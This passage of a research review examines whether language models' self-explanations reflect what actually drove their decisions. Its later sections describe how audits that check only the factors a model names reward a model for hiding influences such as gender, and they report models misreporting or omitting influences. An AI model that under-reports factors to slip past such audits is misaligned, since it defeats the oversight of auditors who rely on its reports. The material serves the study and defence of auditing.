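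They also tested the regressions on changes to the text itself. A language model rewrote each text to reflect different weights, for instance by turning "thoroughly uninteresting" into "somewhat engaging". The original model then gave a new probability and new weights, and the regression predicted the probability from the weights. Its predictions generally had smaller errors than those of simple baselines and LIME, though SHAP did slightly better in two cases. This is better evidence than altering the weights alone, because the input changed. But the model reported both the weights and the probability, so the test mainly shows that the two agree.

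Chen and colleagues also asked people whether each coefficient pointed in the expected direction. On gastroenterology cases, agreement with three specialists ranged from 46% to 70% across the four models, while the specialists agreed with one another 63.5% of the time. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this agreement measures whether the explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

### What change would have altered the answer

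A counterfactual question asks the model how the input would have to differ to change its decision. Unlike a list of factors, the answer tells the user what to change, and the experimenter can check it by making that change.

The correct answer to a counterfactual question may be a different factor from the correct top-1 answer. In the drug example, efficacy contributed more than safety to the original decision. But lowering A's efficacy from high to medium still leaves A with a 55% chance of being chosen, while lowering its safety from high to medium cuts that chance to 45%. Safety is the only attribute where a one-step change makes B the more likely choice.

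A useful counterfactual must be valid, meaning that the change alters the model's answer, and usually minimal, meaning that no smaller change would do so. "If A were low on everything, I would choose B" is valid but almost useless because it is not minimal. "If A had medium efficacy" is a small change, but the model would probably still choose A. Mayne notes that minimality matters less when the user only wants a rough idea of which inputs lead to a different answer.

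In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both properties. They had seven models predict income from age and education, and house prices and heart disease from four features each. Each model made a prediction for every combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so the researchers could look up the nearest case with the opposite answer. They then asked each model to revise each case so that the model's own answer would change. In one prompt they asked for any such revision, and in the other they asked for the smallest.

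To compare changes in different features, they divided each change by that feature's full range and averaged over the features. Excess distance is how much further a revision went than the nearest valid one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows their results averaged over the seven models.

| Task and request | Valid revisions | Excess distance of valid revisions | Exactly the smallest valid change |
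|---|---|---|---|
| Income, any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income, smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House price, any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 1% |
| House price, smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease, any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 1% |
| Heart disease, smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When free to make any change, the models made very large ones. To turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave it the maximum size and number of rooms and floors 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the models usually made one that was too small. About half or more of the revisions that did alter the decision were the smallest possible, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a small change works whenever the case is already close to the decision boundary.

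Several other explanations for the failures have little support. Rewording each request 20 ways made little difference for the model tested, Llama 3.3 70B. Its predictions were also stable, and 91.4% of its failed revisions on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. The distance calculation wasn't the main obstacle either, since o3 made no errors in 1,000 trials when it only had to pick the closest of four cases. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answers. Telling it to make these predictions raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

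Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) later reported results that look more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, they asked ten open models to make the smallest edits to film reviews and sentence pairs that would change the model's own classification. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between success and general ability.

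The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model needs no special knowledge of itself to turn a negative review into a positive one, because replacing "terrible" with "great" would also change most other classifiers' answers. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, but they couldn't know the smallest edit that would have worked, so their results don't contradict the trade-off in the table.

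Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt in which the model first identified the key evidence for its answer and then edited that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with evidence people had marked, but they tended to change the model's answer less often. Asking for the main factors first, as a top-k probe does, may therefore make a counterfactual look better but be less accurate.

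### Asking about one particular change

When the user already suspects a factor, the simplest question to ask the model is whether changing that factor would have changed its answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026, *Would this change your answer?*) built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in models' replies to real prompts, edits the prompts and measures what happens. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 replies. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. The matching yes-or-no question for the model is whether renaming the parameters would have changed its description.

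This format can cover an influence that would never appear in the model's unprompted answers, such as the position of an option. But the user has to think of the factor first and include decoys among the questions, as with a closed list. Karvonen and colleagues took their decoys from hypotheses that had seemed promising but failed when tested.

A yes-or-no answer also needs a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues count a change as having an effect if it moves the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moves the rate by at most 15. They don't ask about cases in between. In the drug example, making the drugs equal on efficacy or safety moves the chance of A by 29 or 24 points, so neither factor would become a question. Durability and adherence, at 11 and 14 points, would count as having no effect, although each made A less likely. A correct "no" therefore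 means only that the effect was no more than 15 points.

As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can rerun the model can change the input and see whether the decision changes, instead of asking the model. Asking is mainly useful when reruns are impractical, or for training and testing self-reports.

### Matching the format to the question

The table assumes that the experimenter has saved the model's choice of drug A and asks about it afterwards.

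| What the user wants to know | Format | Question about the drugs | Correct answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one cause dominated | Top-1 probe that allows "tied" | Which factor contributed most to choosing A over B? | Efficacy, or "tied" if a margin of 0.2 is too small to count | Contributions fitted to many choices, and their margin |
| How important each factor was | A signed number for every factor | How strongly did each factor push you towards A (positive) or B (negative), if the strongest push is 100? | Efficacy +100, safety +83, durability −50, adherence −67 | The same fitted contributions, rescaled |
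| What to change | Counterfactual | What is the smallest change to A's ratings that would make you more likely to choose B? | Safety from high to medium | Make the change and ask again several times; try smaller changes too |
| Whether a given input mattered | Yes or no about one change | If the drugs had been equal on efficacy, would you have been more likely to choose B? | Yes, because the chance of A falls from 69% to 40% | Repeated answers with and without the change |

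## Training models to report better, and auditing what they report

A better question or format can't help a model that lacks the information to answer, but training might, because researchers can use the measurements that score a probe to train the model on which of its reports were right. Plunkett and colleagues made models' reported weights more accurate this way, and other researchers have trained models to name what an answer depended on. Trained models still make mistakes, so people have to check their reports, and which reports they check can affect what a model says.

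### Training the closing line

Zhou and colleagues conducted the most thorough of these studies, applying their training method, CREDIT, to the closing line "RELIED ON:". A typical prompt contains a trivia question and a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model answers, then uses the closing line to name any supplied information its answer depended on, or writes "none".

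To test whether the suggestion influenced the model's answer, Zhou and colleagues ask the same question four more times without it. They call the suggestion influential if the model gave the suggested answer and at most one of the four new answers matches it. They call it non-influential if the model rejected it or if at least three of the new answers match it. They don't score the few cases in between.

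Before training anything, they tested eleven frontier models (recent commercial systems, including some smaller versions) on 1,708 questions, each asked once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.66. The table shows six of the eleven.

| Model | Credits the suggestion when influential | Credits it when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
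|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited most of them, but it was almost as likely to credit suggestions that made no difference. When the closing line named nothing, the rest of the response rarely mentioned the influence either.

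Some of the "influential" labels are probably wrong. If a model would give the suggested answer 30% of the time anyway, this test labels the suggestion influential in about 20% of cases even when it has no effect. Frontier models seldom follow suggestions (Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 influential cases), so these false positives could make up a noticeable share of their influential cases. But they can't explain rates as low as 1% or 10%.

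The prompt's wording may also contribute. Its instruction to write "none" if the model answered from its own knowledge alone arguably covers cases where the suggestion helped the model retrieve something it had already learned. Zhou and colleagues tried a stricter instruction on three open models, asking for information without which the answer would have been different. This changed how often the models credited the user more than how accurately they did so. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.56 on the main test questions, while Qwen3-14B fell from 0.80 to 0.76 because it credited nearly every influential suggestion but also 46% of the others.

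How often a model credited one kind of information didn't predict how often it credited another. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited a user's suggestion in 8% of the cases where the suggestion influenced it, but credited an answer key in the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which precede the conversation) in 92%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never credited the answer key, but it influenced them in only 8 and 14 cases, respectively.

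CREDIT turns the labels into training data. It keeps the model's reasoning and answer and rewrites only the last line. If the suggestion was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the line reads "none". Zhou and colleagues then fine-tune the model on these corrected responses, which cover suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI.

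| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After | Omission rate before | After | False-attribution rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

These scores for user suggestions come from 105 test questions. On the 1,708 questions used to test the frontier models, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. That is still well above GPT-5.5's score, although none of the frontier models had this training.

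The training needed correct labels. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the closing lines between examples, so that the model learned the format but not when to use it, accuracy stayed at 0.50. They also tried training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, by inserting a sentence into the examples with influential suggestions that said the suggestion was shaping the answer. The trained model's reasoning then identified influence with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its closing line stayed at 0.50, so a user who saw only the answer would have learned nothing from the improved reasoning. These training examples still ended in "none", but that doesn't explain the failure, since leaving the line out of the training gave almost the same result.

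### What the trained line adds

A user could get most of this accuracy by assuming that the suggestion mattered whenever the answer agrees with it. This rule scores 0.76 to 0.89 across the three main models and question sets. On the largest set, it beats CREDIT for the DeepSeek model built on Qwen (0.87 against 0.80). It works because models rarely give a particular wrong answer unless someone has suggested it.

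The closing line is useful mainly when the answer agrees with the user, because the rule can't be used to tell whether the model took that answer from the user or would have given it anyway. In these cases, CREDIT raised the three main models' scores from between 0.49 and 0.68 to between 0.69 and 0.82.

Zhou and colleagues also provide something close to an outsider's guess. For answers that agreed with the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer ranked a random influential case above a random non-influential one 78% of the time. Adding the model's closing line raised this to 87%. When the classifier was also given whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 91% without the closing line, which added only 3 points. The line carries some extra information, but much of what it conveys is predictable from the question. Zhou and colleagues claim that the model's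 reports are accurate, not that the model introspects.

The trained Qwen3-8B still sometimes misreports in its closing line whether a user's suggestion changed its answer. Asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without a suggestion. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer but wrote "RELIED ON: none". Asked how many houses a game of Monopoly has, it always answered 32 without a suggestion, but when the user suggested 32, it claimed that it wouldn't have given that answer otherwise. In a sample of 50 false attributions, 48 were of this second kind.

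Training also made the closing line less consistent with the reasoning. In responses where the model drafted the line while reasoning, the final version contradicted the draft 26% of the time, up from 2% before training. Even so, the final versions are more accurate on average.

Rerunning the model is still more accurate than asking it. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one extra answer without the suggestion reproduces their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This estimate is slightly high because the extra answer is one of the four used to set each label. The trained line is for cases where rerunning is difficult, such as when a user receives a single reply or a tool's output has already shaped a long chain of actions.

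The results also depend on which kinds of information the training covers. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting search results (0.72 to 0.53) because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on all four kinds of information raised the search-result score to 0.84. It also helped with two kinds the model hadn't seen in training, a user's claim to be an expert (0.68 to 0.79) and an answer in the question's metadata (0.51 to 0.75). About half of the metadata gain disappears if copying the metadata tag counts as giving credit.

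Training barely improved the model's reporting of notes in the system prompt. When a note stated an answer, Qwen3-8B nearly always adopted it, yet the trained model credited the note in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer. This training is therefore unlikely to reveal the effect of instructions that a company puts in the system prompt.

Most of these tests supply a single piece of information, whereas in a top-1 probe the model has to choose between factors. Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing this choice, using prompts in which two sources support different answers. On 500 questions, CREDIT raised the three main models' scores from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. But when the influential source was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases.

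### Rewards and one-word answers

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward good explanations instead of supplying them. They insert a single word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into a question. In one illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. Adding the word "secretly" before "stayed late" might change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed its answer, or leaves out one that didn't.

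This reward works only if the examples include enough cases of real influence. Cheah and colleagues made half the cases influential, so a model that never mentions the insertion earns only half the reward. When Zhou and colleagues tried a variant without this balance, about 79% of the training responses showed no influence. Their model kept writing "none" and stayed near chance at 0.51. It also started to answer more accurately, since a model that rejects a wrong suggestion can truthfully report no influence. The variant differed from the original method in other ways too, so its failure is weak evidence against that method.

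Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between a factor's influence and its mention. For inserted words, the correlation rose to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. For hints, it rose from near zero to 0.66 in Llama and 0.61 in Qwen. On balanced data, a correlation of 0.66 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most 0.83.

The figures for hints need some caution. Cheah and colleagues report the same values, 0.664 and 0.607, for a different experiment, in which they trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. One pair may be a copying error. They also took their influence labels from the models before training and didn't measure how much the decisions changed afterwards. They note that some of the gain may therefore come from decisions moving towards the old labels.

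The models in the yes-or-no experiment learned to detect influence but still didn't mention it in their explanations. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of gap between a model's reasoning and its closing line. A team that wants accurate answers to an attribution probe should therefore train the model on the probe's answer format rather than rely on improvement in other formats to carry over.

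*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* uses an attribution method to produce the correct answers for training. The method replaces each word of a text in turn with a redaction mark and selects the word whose redaction most reduces the probability of the model's prediction. For "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". The researchers trained two Tulu 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to give the selected word when asked for the most important one. They then tested on new texts whether redacting the word the model named changed its prediction.

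On sentiment classification, the share of named words that passed this test rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. These figures look low mainly because the answer is limited to one word. Even the attribution method's own choices changed the prediction in only 34% and 30% of a sample of training examples. With only two labels, no other single word could do better, because the method picks the word with the largest effect. The trained models were therefore close to the limit for a one-word answer.

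As with the edited film reviews, a model could score well here by learning which words usually carry sentiment, without getting better at knowing what drove its own decision. Training on the correct sentiment labels alone produced little or no improvement. This shows that the gain came from the explanations, but it doesn't rule out that the model only learned from them which words usually carry sentiment.

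| Training | Carried over to | Weak or no improvement | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected closing line (Zhou and colleagues) | New questions, longer passages, claimed expertise, question metadata | System-prompt notes | Models above 14 billion parameters, open-ended answers |
| Reward for accurate mentions (Cheah and colleagues) | New datasets | From hints to inserted words; from inserted words to hints, a correlation of only 0.18 in Llama and no clear effect in Qwen | Models above 8 billion parameters, loss of accuracy on the task |
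| One-word explanations (*Investigating Training and Generalization*) | Longer word lists, other explanation styles, some new tasks | Naming the key word in news articles, where the smaller model got worse (25% to 20%) | Models above 13 billion parameters, tasks other than classification |

None of the three studies trained a model to name the largest of several contributions, as a top-1 probe requires. Their labels record whether something changed the answer or, in the one-word study, which single removal had the largest effect. For decisions like the one in the drug example, a team could instead build labels from fitted contributions, but it is unknown whether training on them would work.

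### Checking only some of the reports

Testing 6 factors with 5 repeats each in 200 decisions takes 6,000 calls, plus another 1,000 to see how often the answers change without an edit. Most teams with a system in daily use can therefore check only a sample of its decisions. An obvious way to save calls is to check only the factors the model names.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that this rewards under-reporting. In their setup, the model rates each factor's influence from 0 to 1. The auditor then replaces a factor several times and records the share of replacements that change the answer. The Counterfactual Brier Score compares the two:

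$$S=-\sum_{j}(p_j-\hat D_j)^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's rating of factor $j$ and $\hat D_j$ is the measured share, and the sum covers the factors the auditor checks. A perfect score is 0. If the factor's true influence is $\Delta_j$ and the auditor makes $n$ replacements, the expected penalty for a checked factor is

$$(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}.$$

The first part is zero when the rating is accurate. The second comes from sampling noise and doesn't depend on the rating. So if the auditor decides what to check without looking at the ratings, the model gets its best expected score by reporting accurately.

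An unchecked factor adds no penalty. If a high rating makes a check more likely, even an accurate high rating exposes the model to the noise penalty. The model can avoid both the check and the penalty by rating the factor zero.

Suppose two factors each have an influence of 0.5, and the auditor can check one of them with three replacements. The table compares the expected penalties for an accurate report and for one that rates both factors zero. It uses Zhang and colleagues' convention that the auditor skips rating-based checks when every rating is zero.

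| How the auditor chooses checks | Penalty for an accurate report | Penalty for rating both zero |
|---|---|---|
| All in proportion to the ratings | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10% at random, the rest by rating | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 40% at random, the rest by rating | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| All at random | 0.083 | 0.333 |

In this example, accurate reporting beats complete silence once more than 25% of the checks are random. The random checks replace some of those based on the ratings, so the total number of planned checks stays the same.

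Giving the model extra reward for each reported factor that the auditor checks removes the incentive to omit factors, but it creates an incentive to claim small influences for factors that had none.

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument with a simulated agent that always chooses the report with the best expected score, using influences measured in 4,000 cases from five commercial models and four question sets. When the auditor used the agent's ratings to choose which factors to check, the agent reported 63% of factors accurately and rated the other 37% zero. The 63% were apparently the factors without influence, for which zero is accurate, so the agent hid nearly all the factors that had influence. With random checks it reported every factor accurately, and with 10% random checks it reported about 98% accurately. Two other standard scoring rules gave the same pattern, so the problem is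 how the auditor selects checks, not this particular score.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave the five models a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose silence under rating-based checks and accuracy under random checks. But the prompt also told them to pick the highest reward, so this mostly shows that they can find the largest number in a list. They adapted much less when the menu omitted the rewards. When they played repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they did hide more factors under rating-based checks.

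Current models may therefore not exploit such a rule without help. The risk is greater if a developer uses audit scores as a training reward, because training can reinforce under-reporting even if the model never works out the rule.

A random share of 10% also isn't always enough. It worked in the simulation, probably because many measured influences were close to 0 or 1, where noise is low. Suppose one factor always changes the answer and another does so 10% of the time, and the auditor again checks one factor with three replacements. By the same arithmetic, a model gains by hiding the smaller factor unless at least 35% of the checks are random. With 30 replacements per check, the threshold falls to about 5%. Small influences, such as a slight bias in hiring, need more random checks or more replacements per check.

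### When only the named factors face a check

An extreme case of this rule is an audit of a top-k probe that checks every factor the model names and no others. Such an audit can detect false attributions but never omissions, because it doesn't check any factor the model left out.

In the earlier example of 1,000 factors, the model named 40 of the 100 that had influence and 90 of the 900 that didn't. Checking only the named factors would expose all 90 false attributions but none of the 60 omissions. A second model that named ten factors, all influential, would pass every check while omitting the other 90 influential factors.

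If a probe asks for at most k factors, or accepts "none", a model can list fewer factors and so have fewer chances to fail the audit. If the probe demands exactly k, the model can't shorten its list, but it can still choose which influences to disclose. For example, a hiring model influenced by experience, education and gender could answer a top-2 probe with "experience, education". Both factors would pass the audit, and the auditor wouldn't test gender because the model didn't list it.

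One case from Zhang and colleagues shows how this could happen. The question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on the maths questions and John did well, then asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated the importance of gender as zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the gender information. An audit of the named factors would have missed this. The case isn't clear evidence of bias, because if the edit swapped Helen and John, the correct answer would change too. The auditor has to choose edits that leave the correct answer the same.

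For a top-1 or top-k probe, the simplest remedy is to sample whole decisions. An auditor could draw 50 of the 200 decisions at random, without looking at the model's answers, and test all six factors in each. With five repeats, this takes 1,500 calls plus 250 for the unedited prompts. Every factor then has the same 25% chance of being tested, whether or not the model names it. Testing all the factors in a decision also shows whether the named one had the largest effect, which testing factors in isolation can't show. The drawback is limited precision, since an agreement rate of 60% across 50 decisions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and five repeats per factor can reliably identify only large influences.

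Random sampling removes the reward for hiding a factor, but it may still miss one with a small effect. If an auditor suspects that gender has an effect of about 5 percentage points, running 1,600 calls on gender alone (800 per version), spread over many applications, makes more sense than waiting for random checks to find it. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest giving extra weight to factors that are critical to safety or that models have often under-reported.

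### What to record beside a result

Readers can't interpret a claim that a model named the right factor 64% of the time unless they know how the experimenter obtained that number. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests of self-explanations should account for randomness in the answers and the effects of small changes to the prompt, and that a single run is not definitive evidence. The record below is for an invented test of the drug probe.

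| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, temperature and thinking setting, the same for decision and probe |
| Prompt | Full text of the decision prompt and the probe, with the probe asked in a later turn |
| List | Efficacy, safety, adherence, durability, tied, other, unknown |
| Order | Four balanced orders; the stated factor changed with the order in 12% of decisions |
| k | Exactly one |
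| Repeats | Four probe answers per decision; 100 answers to each edited prompt |
| Reference | Contributions from a regression on 4,800 choices, taking the option the model actually chose |
| Margin | Median of 0.5; "tied" counts as correct below 0.2 |
| Selection | 50 of 200 decisions, drawn at random before anyone saw the probe answers |
| Result | 64% agreement, with 55% for a guesser who sees only the profiles and the choice |

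The reference and the margin are probably the most important entries to add, because without them a reader can't tell a false report from a close call or a disagreement between two definitions of "drove". The experimenter should also keep the individual answers so that another researcher can rescore them against a different reference without rerunning the model.

An agreement rate, like a set of reported weights, needs rechecking when the system changes, whether through a new model version, a reworded prompt or an extra document in the context.

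### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge self-explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. An explanation can describe a model's decision process accurately and still be too technical for a patient or loan applicant to use. Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

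Their position has some tension, because they also describe self-explanations as questionably faithful yet potentially highly actionable. The two claims are compatible if the explanation serves as an argument about the case and not as a report about the model. If a model recommends drug A and cites its efficacy, a doctor can look up the efficacy data and judge whether the point is sound. That helps the doctor even if the model would have chosen A regardless of its efficacy. One use they propose is for models to present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

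Many people who use an attribution probe, however, want to know about the model itself, and for them an answer is useful only if it is faithful. A rejected applicant wants to know which factor to change, and an auditor wants to know whether gender affected the result. If the model names experience when the cause was gender, the applicant may spend a year gaining experience and be rejected again.

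Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring how useful explanations are by comparing people's decisions with and without them, but they don't run any such experiments. Zhou and colleagues haven't tested whether users act on the closing lines. For a loan system, researchers could give one group of loan officers only the model's recommendation and another group the recommendation with its named factor, then count how many of the model's mistakes each group corrects. The second group could do worse if the explanations make wrong recommendations more convincing.
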